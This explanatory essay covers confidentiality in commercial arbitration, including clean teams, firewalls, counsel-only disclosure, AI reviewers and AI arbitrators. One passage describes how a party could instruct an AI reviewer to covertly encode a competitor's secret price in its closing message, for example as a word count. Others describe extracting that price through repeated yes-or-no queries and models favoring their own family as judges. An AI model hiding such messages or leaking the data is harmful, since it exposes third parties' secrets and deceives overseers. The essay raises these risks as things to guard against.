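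Another solution is to combine the cases, which the JAMS rules allow when the cases have common issues of fact or law. The customers would then hear the same arguments as the supplier, but they might also learn one another's prices unless the arbitrator kept the pricing documents separate.

### Whether secrecy shelters wrongdoing

Critics of confidential arbitration most often have in mind *Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments* (2023). In 2010 Nigeria agreed to supply natural gas for 20 years to P&ID, a small company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and P&ID agreed to build a plant to process it. Nigeria never supplied the gas and P&ID never built the plant. P&ID began an arbitration in London and in 2017 won $6.6 billion, which interest had raised to about $11 billion by 2023.

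The High Court then found that P&ID had obtained the awards by fraud, which the three experienced arbitrators had not noticed. P&ID had bribed a Nigerian government lawyer when the contract was made, and kept paying her during the arbitration to hide the bribery. It had relied on false evidence about how the contract came about. It had also obtained Nigeria's confidential legal documents and used them to follow Nigeria's thinking on the case.

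Justice Robin Knowles blamed several weaknesses, including poor work by some of Nigeria's lawyers. He also observed that privacy had kept the press and public from following a case that involved a large amount of public money. Journalists might have asked how a company with almost no assets had won such a contract. But bribery and false evidence also occur in open court, and the payments had begun before the arbitration.

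The courts caught the fraud only because P&ID tried to collect the money, which brought the case into public view and gave Nigeria a reason to investigate, since it stood to lose billions of dollars. Nigeria used American court orders to obtain bank records. It also needed an English judge to extend the 28-day deadline for challenging an award, which it had missed by years. A company that lost $4,800 to false server logs would be unlikely to do any of this.

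The better reply is that a duty of confidentiality need not cover evidence of a crime. English law already allows disclosure in the interests of justice, and JAMS arbitrators can refuse to turn a settlement into an award if they think its terms are illegal. The case for openness is also stronger in disputes that involve governments than in the labelling dispute, where neither the money nor the service is public. Another defense of confidentiality, published on LexBlog, is that publishing awards could raise costs because lawyers would feel obliged to cite them alongside court judgments. That is a reasonable objection to using awards as precedents, but it does not answer the concern about fraud.

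### What the labelling companies would need to agree

The supplier and the buyer could settle most of these questions before their agents trade. The supplier would probably write the clauses once and offer them to every customer. They would cover the following:

1. **Arbitration agreement.** The companies put it in a separate document that names the rules and the legal home of the arbitration, and identifies the June contract by its commitment. A party that goes to court can then file this document without automatically revealing the price.

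2. **Duty of confidentiality.** Both companies promise to keep secret the contract, the existence of the dispute, the evidence, the hearing and the award. The duty covers a document whichever side produces it, and continues after the case ends.

3. **People and software.** Lawyers, experts and service providers sign the same promise before they see anything. Neither company lets its trading agent read the other side's evidence or keep it in memory.

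4. **Permitted disclosures.** The companies can show insurers, auditors and investors what those readers need or the law requires, and no more. The disclosing company gives the other five days' notice if it can. Either may report a suspected crime to the authorities without notice.

5. **Other customers' contracts.** The supplier produces these only under an order from the arbitrator that limits who may read them. It also needs a clause in each of those contracts allowing this, or it could breach one customer's confidentiality in answering another's claim.

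6. **Award and payment.** The arbitrator puts the order to pay in a short document without the price or volume, and gives the reasons separately. The loser pays within 14 days, from escrow if possible. If either side still has to go to court, both will ask the judge to seal the commercial terms, although the judge can refuse.

7. **Related cases.** The arbitrator must tell both companies about any other case involving either of them or the same clause. They agree in advance that the arbitrator may disclose the existence of their own case to parties in related ones, but not its terms or evidence.

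8. **Files.** JAMS keeps electronically filed documents for only 30 days after a case, while P&ID's fraud took years to prove. The companies therefore keep one encrypted copy of the record until the time for fraud claims has passed, and delete the rest.

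## Clean teams, firewalls and counsel-only disclosure

The supplier promised that no customer of similar size pays less than the buyer's $0.012 a call. Someone has to read other customers' contracts to check this, but the buyer isn't allowed to see them. Companies planning a merger and competitors suing each other have much the same problem. They usually choose a few people to read the secret documents and try to stop those people from using or repeating what they learn.

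Suppose the supplier has 40 other customers, and the arbitrator decides that "similar size" means between half and double the buyer's two million calls. Five of them qualify:

| Customer | Calls in June | Price in the contract | Rebate | Price after rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200,000 | $0.0130 | None | $0.0130 |
| B | 1,500,000 | $0.0125 | None | $0.0125 |
| C | 1,900,000 | $0.0120 | $1,900 | $0.0110 |
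| D | 2,600,000 | $0.0120 | None | $0.0120 |
| E | 3,800,000 | $0.0115 | None | $0.0115 |

Customer C pays less than the buyer, but only because of the rebate. Customer E also pays less, though the supplier could argue that a customer with nearly twice the volume isn't similar. Whoever tests the promise therefore needs to see the rebates and any side agreements as well as the contracts. They also need a way to notice if the supplier left out a sixth contract, such as comparing the list of customers with the supplier's invoices and bank receipts.

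### How companies share secrets before a merger

A company that wants to buy a competitor needs some information about its prices, costs and customers before deciding what to pay. If the deal collapses, the two companies go back to competing, but the buyer now knows the other's prices. They can reduce this risk with a clean team, a small vetted group that may see the competitor's sensitive information because its members have no say over pricing or strategy.

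The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews American mergers, published advice on these arrangements in 2018. It recommends sharing only the information the task requires, and sharing less at early stages than at later ones. The labelling supplier could begin with a list of monthly volumes without names. Once the reviewer had identified the five comparable customers, the supplier would produce their contracts and withhold the other 35.

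The FTC recommends keeping anyone responsible for pricing, competitive planning or strategy off the clean team, and having outside lawyers vet every member, including people who join later. This rules out the buyer's purchasing manager, who will negotiate July's contract and is probably the person best able to judge the supplier's prices.

Clean team members read the documents in a data room, usually a restricted website. The FTC advises companies to bar members from downloading or emailing confidential information, and to check that nobody has saved it on a shared drive. If the team has to report to colleagues, it should mask customers' identities and combine their figures, and a lawyer should read the report first. Companies should also consider whether a reader could piece together a secret from several individually harmless documents.

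Combining figures gives little protection when there are only a few of them. If the buyer learned from a report that it and one other customer paid an average of $0.0115, it could use its own price to work out that the other customer paid $0.011.

When the work is over, the recipients destroy the documents and any analysis based on them. The FTC tells the owner to confirm that they have, but gives no method, and an owner can hardly check for a copy it doesn't know about.

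These rules work partly because merging companies want the regulator's approval. The FTC once allowed a merger of hair transplant companies but still brought a case because the two chief executives had repeatedly told each other about future products, discounts and minimum prices. The labelling buyer isn't waiting for anyone's approval, and would benefit from knowing what customer C pays. It would be safer to staff the team entirely with people from outside the buyer's company.

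### Two deals without proper limits

The telecoms company Altice agreed in 2014 to buy PT Portugal, a competitor. Skadden's *European Court Confirms Commission's Highest Fine to Date for Gun-Jumping* (2021) describes how Altice began to act as the owner before it had permission, which lawyers call gun jumping. It told PT Portugal how to run a marketing campaign, and asked for and received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement. The European Commission imposed two fines of €62.25 million each. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altices Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) reports that Altice lost its final appeal on most points, although reductions to one fine lowered the total to about €115 million.

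The EU's General Court accepted that a buyer may need sensitive information to value a business. But Altice kept receiving it after signing the purchase agreement, when it had already settled on a price, according to National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules Gun Jumping*. An arbitrator could apply the same reasoning to the price promise and end the reviewer's access on the day the report is finished.

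The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025) alleges a more direct misuse in a case about crude oil. In July 2021, Verdun Oil agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion, with part of the business going to Verdun's sister company, XCL. According to the complaint, two days after the signing a Verdun sales employee used information from EP's data room to suggest changes to EP's customer prices. An EP employee consulted him while negotiating new contracts and got his approval for them. The complaint also alleges that EP sent daily reports on production and sales by customer to sales and marketing staff at Verdun and XCL, with no limits on who could read or use them.

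This went on for 94 days. The companies settled in January 2025 without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay $5,684,377, half of it from EP. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) calls this a record American penalty for gun jumping. A few months earlier, the events company Legends Hospitality had settled similar allegations for $3.5 million.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025) lists the settlement's conditions for the oil companies' future deals. Antitrust lawyers must supervise any exchange of sensitive information, nobody directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product may see it, and the recipients must destroy it if the deal falls through. The conditions last ten years.

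Neither case shows how often a carefully run clean team leaks, because the European Commission found that Altice had none and the oil companies allegedly put no meaningful limits on access. The penalties were also mainly for taking control too early. In Altice's case, the judges treated the information exchange only as evidence of control, and Hengeler Mueller (2024) notes that they left open whether it could be a violation by itself. The cases do show what salespeople may do with a competitor's prices.

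### A firewall inside one company

Some companies hold competitors' secrets permanently because one division serves another division's rivals. They rely on a firewall, a set of rules and technical barriers that keeps one division's files from the other.

UnitedHealth Group owns the largest health insurer in the United States and a services business, Optum, that also works for rival insurers. In 2021 it proposed to buy Change Healthcare, whose network carries claims between doctors and insurers. Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through it, and Change had the right to reuse the data from about half of those. Claims data can reveal an insurer's discounts and its rules for deciding what to pay. The Source on Healthcare's *DOJ's Challenge of the UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare Merger* describes concern in the industry that UnitedHealth would use the data against its competitors.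 The Justice Department sued to stop the deal.

Judge Carl Nichols ruled for UnitedHealth in September 2022, on condition that it sell Change's claims-editing software. Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group completes $13 billion deal to acquire Change Healthcare* reports that he thought the company's incentives were "not nearly as one-sided as the government suggests". He accepted that UnitedHealth had some incentive to use rivals' data but found a stronger one to protect it. Outside customers had brought Optum around $63 billion in revenue the year before and might leave if they stopped trusting it. The company had had a firewall policy since 2007, its contracts typically let insurers audit its data protection, and nobody produced an example of a breach.

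The government's economist had answered that customers would never find out about misuse and so would have no reason to leave. Nichols considered this speculative. He was deciding whether the government had proved that harm was likely, so the government's lack of evidence counted against it. The economist's point is harder to dismiss for someone choosing a firewall, because a firewall with undetected leaks would also have no known breaches, and much of the testimony that this one worked came from UnitedHealth's own executives.

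A firewall between divisions also doesn't protect the data from outsiders. In February 2024, hackers broke into Change Healthcare's systems and stole data on about 190 million people. An arbitration institution, like Optum, has a reputation to protect, but it still shouldn't keep an archive of every supplier's contracts when it could collect five for one case and then delete them.

### Letting only outside lawyers read

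In litigation, a court can order counsel-only disclosure, which lets one side's outside lawyers and experts see the other side's document but bars them from showing it to their client. Whether a company's own lawyers may see it depends on their work. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a dispute over imports, a trial court had given competitors' data to outside lawyers but refused it to all in-house lawyers. An appeals court rejected the blanket rule and told judges to ask whether each lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking", meaning that the lawyer advises on decisions, such as pricing or product design, that the client makes in light of information about a competitor.

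Under this test, the labelling buyer's in-house litigator might be allowed to read customer C's contract, but an outside lawyer who negotiates the buyer's supply contracts would not be, despite working for a separate firm. The buyer's trading agent would also fail the test, because its job is to agree to prices.

In some competition cases, the European Commission restricts where confidential documents are read as well as who reads them. Outside lawyers and economists sign a confidentiality agreement and work at the Commission for limited hours, on computers without an internet connection. They can't take documents away. They write a report for their client, and officials remove any confidential information from the report before it leaves the room. This would suit the price promise well, because five contracts and their invoices take little time to read and the report can be short.

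The documents may contain the secrets of people who aren't part of the case. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was reviewing two mergers between cable and satellite companies, and asked them for their contracts with television programmers. It planned to show the contracts to outside lawyers and consultants for other companies in the industry, provided that those advisers took no part in competitive decisions. CBS, Disney and other programmers, which weren't part of either merger, objected because the contracts contained their prices. A rival such as Fox could set the price of its sports channel more easily if it knew what Disney charged for ESPN.

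In *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Tatel (2015) set aside the FCC's plan to let lawyers see the contracts because the FCC had not met its own policy on disclosure. The policy required it to show that the contracts were a "necessary link" in the evidence, and it had shown only that they were relevant and probably central. A less revealing version of the information might have been enough. Tatel did think that the safeguards left little risk and that the benefits of disclosure outweighed it.

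Tatel also criticized the timetable. The FCC had changed its rules so that readers could get the contracts five business days after its staff rejected an objection, even if no court had reviewed the decision. He pointed out that an appeal is useless once the contracts have been disclosed.

The decision was a limited victory for the programmers. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that wanted outsiders to have access, called it relatively narrow and noted that the FCC itself could still read everything. That September the FCC ordered the release of programmers' contracts in another merger, after "clarifying" its policy to require only relevance, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *In the Matter of Applications of Charter Communications Inc., et al* (2015), which opposed the order.

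Necessity is still a sensible test for the labelling arbitrator, who could first check whether a masked table like the one above would settle the claim. If the buyer's lawyers need the contracts themselves, the supplier should warn the five customers and give them time to object before anyone reads the contracts.

### How Apple's license terms reached Samsung

Apple sued Samsung in 2011 over the design and technology of its phones. To estimate damages, Samsung's expert, David Teece, analyzed Apple's confidential patent licenses with other companies, including Nokia and Ericsson. A court order allowed Samsung's outside lawyers, but not its business staff, to read the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014) describes how the terms got out.

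In March 2012, a junior lawyer at Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was working late and missed a passage while blacking out the confidential parts of Teece's report. The firm put the report on a file server and emailed instructions for accessing it to more than 90 Samsung employees. They passed it on, and more than 200 people who weren't authorized to see the terms eventually received them.

That June, Daniel Shim, an in-house lawyer at Samsung, sent a licensing executive the terms of Apple's license with Nokia. Shim said the terms came from a different document, a spreadsheet he was allowed to see, in which the companies' names were blacked out. He said he recognized Nokia because its entry was the only one in euros. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal was skeptical because Shim had remembered none of this under oath six days earlier. Grewal also didn't believe Shim's claim that he had never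 used the leaked report. But if Shim's explanation was true, the currency was enough to identify Nokia even with its name blacked out.

The firm had a good chance to stop the leak in December 2012, when it sent Shim the report again and the same junior lawyer noticed the mistake. A senior colleague asked Shim to delete the email, but nobody told Apple or Nokia, or looked for the copies already in circulation. Two weeks later the firm sent Shim a corrected version, along with an email chain that showed exactly where the confidential passage was in the old one.

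Nokia found out about the leak in June 2013, while negotiating its own license with Samsung. According to Nokia's Paul Melin, Samsung's Seungho Ahn recited the terms of the Apple license and said that "all information leaks". Ahn said he had estimated the figure from public sources and only pretended to be sure of it. Nokia went to court on July 1. Quinn Emanuel told Nokia about the leak on July 16, and Apple's lawyers heard on August 1.

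Grewal read more than 20,000 pages of evidence in private but could not establish that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations with Nokia or Ericsson. He found each of Samsung's innocent explanations for Ahn's knowledge weak, but together they left him unpersuaded that Samsung had used it. He did not punish the original mistake, which he thought could happen to anyone, but he sanctioned Samsung and the firm for letting the report spread, and the firm for failing to tell Apple promptly.

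Apple and Nokia had asked for much harsher remedies, including a ten-year ban on representing anyone against Nokia. Grewal instead ordered Quinn Emanuel to have every copy at Samsung removed within 14 days. For the rest of the litigation, each side had to get the other's approval of redacted documents before distributing them. Samsung and the firm also had to pay $1,145,027.95 of Nokia's legal costs and $893,825.77 of Apple's, according to ABA Journal's *Samsung and Quinn Emanuel must pay $2M*. Quinn Emanuel argued for a reduction because Apple had also failed to redact Nokia's terms in a public filing. Grewal thought this irrelevant, but it suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

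The labelling companies could avoid this problem by having whoever reads the supplier's contracts write a new document that contains only the conclusion, instead of blacking out parts of a longer one. A second person would then check the new document. A price left in by mistake is easier to spot in a two-sentence report than in a 100-page one.

### What a reader cannot forget

Deleting the Teece report from Samsung's computers couldn't make its readers forget it. In *FTC v. Exxon* (1980), an American appeals court observed that people find it very hard to set aside something they have learned, even with good intentions. The broadcasters' trade association also argued in the FCC case, according to Next TV's *NAB To Court*, that nothing in practice would stop outside lawyers from using their knowledge of the contracts when they later advised other clients on how to negotiate.

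Such use needn't be dishonest. A lawyer who has seen that customer C pays $0.011 may tell the buyer in August that $0.0115 "sounds high", without thinking about where the impression came from. Nobody could prove a breach, just as Grewal couldn't with Ahn. Fortune's *Judge sanction for Samsung's leak of Apple secrets is public shaming* (2014) quotes Grewal's view that protective orders work only because lawyers and clients obey them.

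Courts therefore sometimes restrict what work the reader can take on afterwards. In American patent cases, a lawyer who sees a competitor's technical plans may have to stay out of drafting related patents for a year or more. The labelling reviewer could promise not to advise anyone on labelling prices for twelve months, by which time customer C's price may be out of date. This would be easy for an accountant who works in many industries, but a specialist in AI services would have to turn down a lot of work, and few would do that for a claim worth $2,000.

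### Answering evidence the buyer has not seen

Keeping the contracts from the buyer also makes it harder for the buyer to argue its case. Suppose the supplier says that customer C pays less because its contract promises only that 95% of calls will return on time. The buyer's engineers might know that the supplier runs every customer's calls on the same servers, so C gets the same service for less. The buyer's lawyer has read C's contract but can't ask the engineers about it without revealing its terms. If only a neutral reviewer has read it, nobody on the buyer's side knows to ask.

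Judges have taken this objection seriously. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that, without Parliament's authorization, the government could not defend a civil claim with evidence that neither the claimants nor their own lawyers could see. The judges recognized that trade secrets sometimes call for limits on who reads a document, and English courts often restrict such documents to named lawyers and experts. EU judges annulled the European Commission's decision to block UPS's purchase of the delivery company TNT because the Commission had changed its economic model without showing UPS the final version. UPS's right to defend itself included being able to question the method.

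The Samsung case also raised the reverse problem, because Apple and Nokia couldn't read Samsung's evidence. Samsung told Grewal that no evidence showed a deliberate leak, and supported this with confidential communications with its lawyers. Judge Lucy Koh warned that deciding a case on documents only the judge had seen could violate due process. Her *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015) upheld an order to give Nokia 92 of the 279 documents, because Samsung couldn't rely on them while keeping them secret.

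In arbitration, the companies can agree to limits on disclosure that a court might not impose. For example, the World Intellectual Property Organization's arbitration rules let the arbitrator appoint a confidentiality adviser, who reads the secret documents and answers specific questions about them without showing the documents to the other side or even to the arbitrator. The companies' agreement to such limits matters because, under the New York Convention, a court can refuse to enforce an award if the losing side was unable to present its case.

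A fair procedure for the price promise could give the buyer nearly everything except the contracts:

1. The buyer comments on the definition of "similar size" and on the treatment of rebates before anyone opens a contract.
2. The buyer answers a standard list of questions in advance, such as whether a weaker service promise justifies a lower price. Its answers then can't reveal which of these points came up.
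3. The supplier may not rely on any document that the reviewer hasn't seen, and a senior employee certifies that the list of customers is complete.
4. The reviewer tells the buyer which arguments affected the result, without giving names, prices or volumes.
5. If the result depends on a disputed judgment, such as whether customer E is similar, the buyer's outside lawyer may read that contract and respond.

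The buyer still gets less than it would in an open hearing, because the supplier might have misled the reviewer in a way that only the buyer would have recognized. But without some restriction on who can read the contracts, the supplier would have good reason to refuse to produce them, and the buyer might have no way to test the promise.

Cost also limits the use of these arrangements. Twenty hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour comes to $10,000, five times the refund at stake. A neutral reviewer is the only one of these options that a single customer might be able to afford.

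### An AI system as the clean team

An AI system could read the contracts for a few dollars or less. The arbitration institution would start a separate copy, or instance, of a language model, give it the contracts and the agreed questions, collect its answers and delete the session. This could solve the problem of memory better than any person's promise, because a language model doesn't ordinarily learn from the documents people give it. Training sets the numbers that determine its responses, and a contract stays only in the session's temporary text. An instance has no other clients or career, and the next one starts without any knowledge of customer C.

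The low cost would also allow more checking. The instance could read all 40 contracts and every invoice, instead of relying on the supplier to pick out the relevant ones. Before the real review, the companies could test the instance on invented contracts with a hidden rebate. Afterwards, a second instance could repeat the review without adding another person who knew the prices, as a second lawyer would.

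Even if the reviewing instance is separate from the buyer's trading agent, the buyer may run both. If they share an account, the buyer's engineers can read the review session, and a shared memory file could pass customer C's price to the agent that negotiates in July. The reviewing instance should run in an account that belongs to the arbitration institution and has no connection to either company's systems. Even then, the AI company that runs the model might be able to read the contracts, and it could be one of the supplier's competitors, since large AI companies sell models that can label images.

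Deleting the session doesn't necessarily delete the logs. An AI company may keep prompts and answers for weeks to look for abuse, and copies can remain in backups. A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The order covered new conversations until September and exempted some business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data. An arbitration institution would want that kind of contract. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor meant to keep data from the machine's operator, could reduce the need to trust the AI company.

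The instance's report can reveal as much as a person's. Suppose the buyer may ask whether any similar customer pays less than a given price, and may repeat the question with different prices. There are 70 possible prices from $0.0050 to $0.0119 in steps of $0.0001. Each answer can rule out about half of them, so seven truthful answers are enough to find the lowest price exactly, even if the instance never states a price. The companies should therefore fix the questions before the review starts and allow only one round.

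Unlike a lawyer, an AI reviewer could also learn everything the buyer's engineers know before the review and be deleted afterwards. The buyer would brief its own instance on details such as how the supplier's servers work and which excuses to distrust, so the instance would never need to come back for instructions. It would read customer C's contract in the institution's account and argue the buyer's side to the arbitrator there. But the buyer could also tell it to encode C's price in its closing message, perhaps as the number of words, so nothing it writes should reach the buyer except through the arbitrator's own short report.

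## AI systems as arbitrators

An AI system that can read the supplier's contracts for the arbitrator could also decide the case, and the main reason to let it do so is lower cost. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) have software draft the decision and a person finalize it. The $2,500 filing fee pays both the association and the human arbitrator. If the buyer couldn't recover that fee from the supplier, it would need a better than 52% chance of winning its $4,800 to break even. Its $2,000 claim over the price promise would cost more to file than it could bring in.

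The software saves 35 to 45% compared with ordinary arbitration, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If that applies to the filing cost, a similar case without the software would cost roughly $3,800 to $4,500, which is nearly the whole credit.

*CyberJurors (2026)* describes online marketplaces that turned to crowdsourced juries because courts and customer service couldn't handle the number of disputes. It also collects 6,000 real cases for testing AI juries. Stone's draft protocol replaces the human arbitrator with AI panels for deals of up to $1,000.

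### The American Arbitration Association's system

The association launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it began with construction disputes between two parties and without live witnesses, so the software never has to judge whether a witness is lying. The association has since opened it to commercial cases, and the labelling dispute would probably qualify. It would go like this:

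1. **Consent.** The buyer files a short description of the claim, the amount and the arbitration clause. The supplier has 10 business days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses, the buyer gets its $2,500 back and the case moves to ordinary arbitration.
2. **Submissions.** The buyer sends its evidence and arguments within 10 business days. The supplier has 10 more to answer, and the buyer another 10 to reply. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator considers anything else.
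3. **Extraction of claims.** The software summarizes each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and produces a timeline and a list of issues. Both companies can comment on the summaries.
4. **Draft award.** The software analyzes the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The companies see neither the analysis nor the draft.
5. **Human review.** An arbitrator, whom the software has picked from the association's list, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and signs the result. After that the companies can ask only for corrections of clerical or arithmetic errors.

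The third step matters a great deal in this case. If the summary said that the supplier's servers must "respond" in time, when the contract says that calls must "return" in time, it would partly decide the case for the supplier, but the buyer could point out the error. If the same error first appeared in the draft award, only the human arbitrator would have a chance to notice it.

The American Arbitration Association reports that cases finish 20 to 25% faster. Its page *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figure in October 2025, before the launch, so the figure may reflect testing more than real cases. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports a larger projected gain, from 60 to 75 days down to 30 to 45. But the deadlines for the response and the submissions add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, so a case could finish in 30 days only if both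 sides filed early. The association doesn't report how many cases its figures cover or how often the human arbitrators changed the drafts, which would be more useful to know than the speed.

The procedure suits the claim for a credit better than the claim over the price promise. The rules have no process for documents that one side isn't allowed to see, and their confidentiality clause binds only the association, so the companies would still need a confidentiality clause of their own.

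In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party to a construction dispute a non-binding prediction of the outcome without needing the other party's consent. If the association extends the tool to commercial disputes, either labelling company could upload their shared contract without telling the other, unless their confidentiality clause forbids it.

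### Confidential awards as training data

The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, helped to build it. Companies that arbitrate with the association generally expect it to keep their cases confidential. The association says its training method protects confidentiality but doesn't explain how.

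If staff removed the names and figures, and the awards never left the association's systems, the association could reasonably argue that no outsider learned anything. That argument would be weaker if the consultancy's engineers read the awards, or if the model can reproduce passages from them.

How easily an award can be removed also depends on what "trained" means here. Removing an award from a model trained on it in the strict sense is very hard. Developers can instead keep documents in a library that the software searches when needed, which makes removal easy. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. A page for the association's *AI Arbitrator* video series adds that the system analyzes only the materials submitted in each case. Other companies' awards therefore probably don't go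 into the prompt, but they could still have shaped the model.

Even a model that never reveals the confidential awards it draws on could put the buyer at a disadvantage. Suppose most of those awards treated a supplier's own records as decisive, and the model's draft award also tends to favor the supplier's records. The buyer can't argue that the earlier cases were different, as it could with published court judgments, because it isn't allowed to read the awards. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that a collection of confidential awards may be selective, and that a model could amplify assumptions common in one industry.

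In their arbitration agreement, the labelling companies can at least bar the institution and its contractors from using the contract, evidence or award from their own case to train or test any system unless both companies consent in writing.

### How models fill a gap in a contract

The June contract doesn't say where to measure response times, so the arbitrator has to work out what the two companies would have meant. Researchers can't easily mark such answers right or wrong, because nobody wrote the missing term. *Generative Gap Filling (2026)* describes masking existing contract terms to get around this problem. An institution could test its own system on contracts that do specify where to measure response times, by hiding that clause and checking whether the system restores it. A good score would show only that the system can predict what companies usually agree to, and the companies in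 this dispute might have wanted something else.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots (2026)* compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether something was legally reasonable. The models' answers broadly followed the participants' but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also favored governments and corporations more than the participants did. This preference matters less in a dispute between two companies than in one between a company and a consumer.

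The wording of a question can hide the ambiguity of a contract term. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs (2026)* objects that his question assumes a single correct answer. *Prompting from the bench (2025)* goes further, arguing that training on huge amounts of text doesn't prepare models for this kind of analysis. An arbitrator who asked a model what "return" means might get a confident definition that the two agents never agreed on. It would be safer to ask for the best argument for each reading and the clauses that support it.

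Agreement among AI arbitrators can also be misleading, because they could agree on a question that divides experienced lawyers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners (2026)*, people and models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. On one answer, the three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 thought that leaving out the decisive section of the law was nearly fatal. Claude identified the same omission but still gave 5.5.

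An earlier study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)*, tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. The models invented material, cited provisions incorrectly and argued weakly. The researchers concluded that models couldn't yet replace human judges or independent examiners in these cases. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test for than for predicting how today's systems would do.

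### Trying the same case again

Because a model can start each session afresh, an institution can give it the same case again and check whether its answer is stable.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes named different winners when asked the same legal question repeatedly, even at the setting that makes their output as predictable as possible. The test used 500 questions based on real two-party cases, each with the facts, the competing arguments and a choice of winner.

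If a model sided with the labelling buyer in 70% of runs, the outcome of a single run would depend partly on chance. The majority of 21 runs would favor the buyer about 97% of the time. Taking the majority makes the result more consistent but not more likely to be correct, and it hides how divided the runs were. The institution would do better to send a 70–30 split to a person.

Changing the instructions can also change the winner. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)*, eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions with and without a list of criteria. The two rankings agreed on which of any two answers was better 91.5% of the time. An arbitration has only two sides, so at a similar rate, the outcome of about one case in twelve would depend on how the institution had written its prompt.

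The results are more encouraging for disputes about facts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration? (2026)* looked at Polymarket, where people bet on events and holders of a digital token vote to settle disputed outcomes. Models that could search public information gave stable answers that closely matched the final results. Most of these disputes arose from late or uncertain evidence rather than unclear rules, so settling them is more like checking which calls were late than deciding what "return" means.

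Parties can write submissions to sway a model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models (2026)* tested how much advocacy sways 20 model configurations acting as judges.

### When the arbitrator and an agent share a provider

The supplier's agent might write its submission with a model from the same developer as the arbitrator's model. Several experiments suggest that a model can favor text from its own family, meaning models from the same developer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other models ranked them. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the preference for other models in the family might be weaker.

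Other studies found less favoritism or none. *CAREBench (2026)* analyzed 7,489 decisions about whether a model's response was acceptable for child safety, and found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient toward responses from their own model families. In *Play Favorites (2025)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models overrated their own answers, but a small Llama model underrated its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge (2026)* found no family effect for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models. *Who Judges Matters (2026)* points out that researchers also have to separate favoritism from quality, because a family's answers may really be better.

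All of these experiments had models grade answers, not decide legal claims, so the effect may be small in an arbitration, but it is easy to guard against. The companies could require a model from a provider that neither of their agents uses. A panel of models from three providers would reduce any favoritism further, but all three providers would then receive the contract.

### Who can read the terms

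Most institutions will probably use a hosted model, which runs on an AI company's machines or a cloud provider's. The contract then passes through more hands than it would with a human arbitrator reading a paper copy:

| Possible exposure | Contractual limit | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | A promise to use the text only to answer the request | Run the model on the institution's own machines, or inside a secure enclave |
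| The platform operator, such as the arbitration institution and its cloud host | The institution's duty of confidentiality, extended to its contractors | A separate encryption key for each case |
| Human reviewers, including the arbitrator, the institution's staff and the provider's abuse-monitoring staff | Signed confidentiality promises, and an agreement that the provider's staff will not read case files | Access for named people, to one case at a time |
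| Stored logs | A fixed deletion date, or an agreement to store nothing | Record times and software versions but not the text |
| Later training | A ban on training and testing with case files | Store case files where training systems can't reach them |

The contractual limits protect the companies only to the extent that they can enforce them, and the buyer would struggle to discover that a provider had kept a copy. The association's rules give the companies little to check, because they describe the AI's access to case data only as "limited and secure". The rules also allow staff to review or direct the AI during a case.

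Deleting logs can conflict with the law. The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems used in dispute resolution as high-risk, and the law firm Akin Gump lists keeping logs among the duties of their users. A log that omits the contract's text might satisfy both the regulator and the companies, but the companies should settle this question before the case starts. Akin Gump also warns that an attacker could get an AI tool to disclose confidential information despite its safeguards.

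A human arbitrator can also expose the contract terms by pasting them into an ordinary chatbot. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* advises arbitrators to check an outside tool's security, privacy and data-retention settings before using it, and generally to disclose that use if it materially affects the case.

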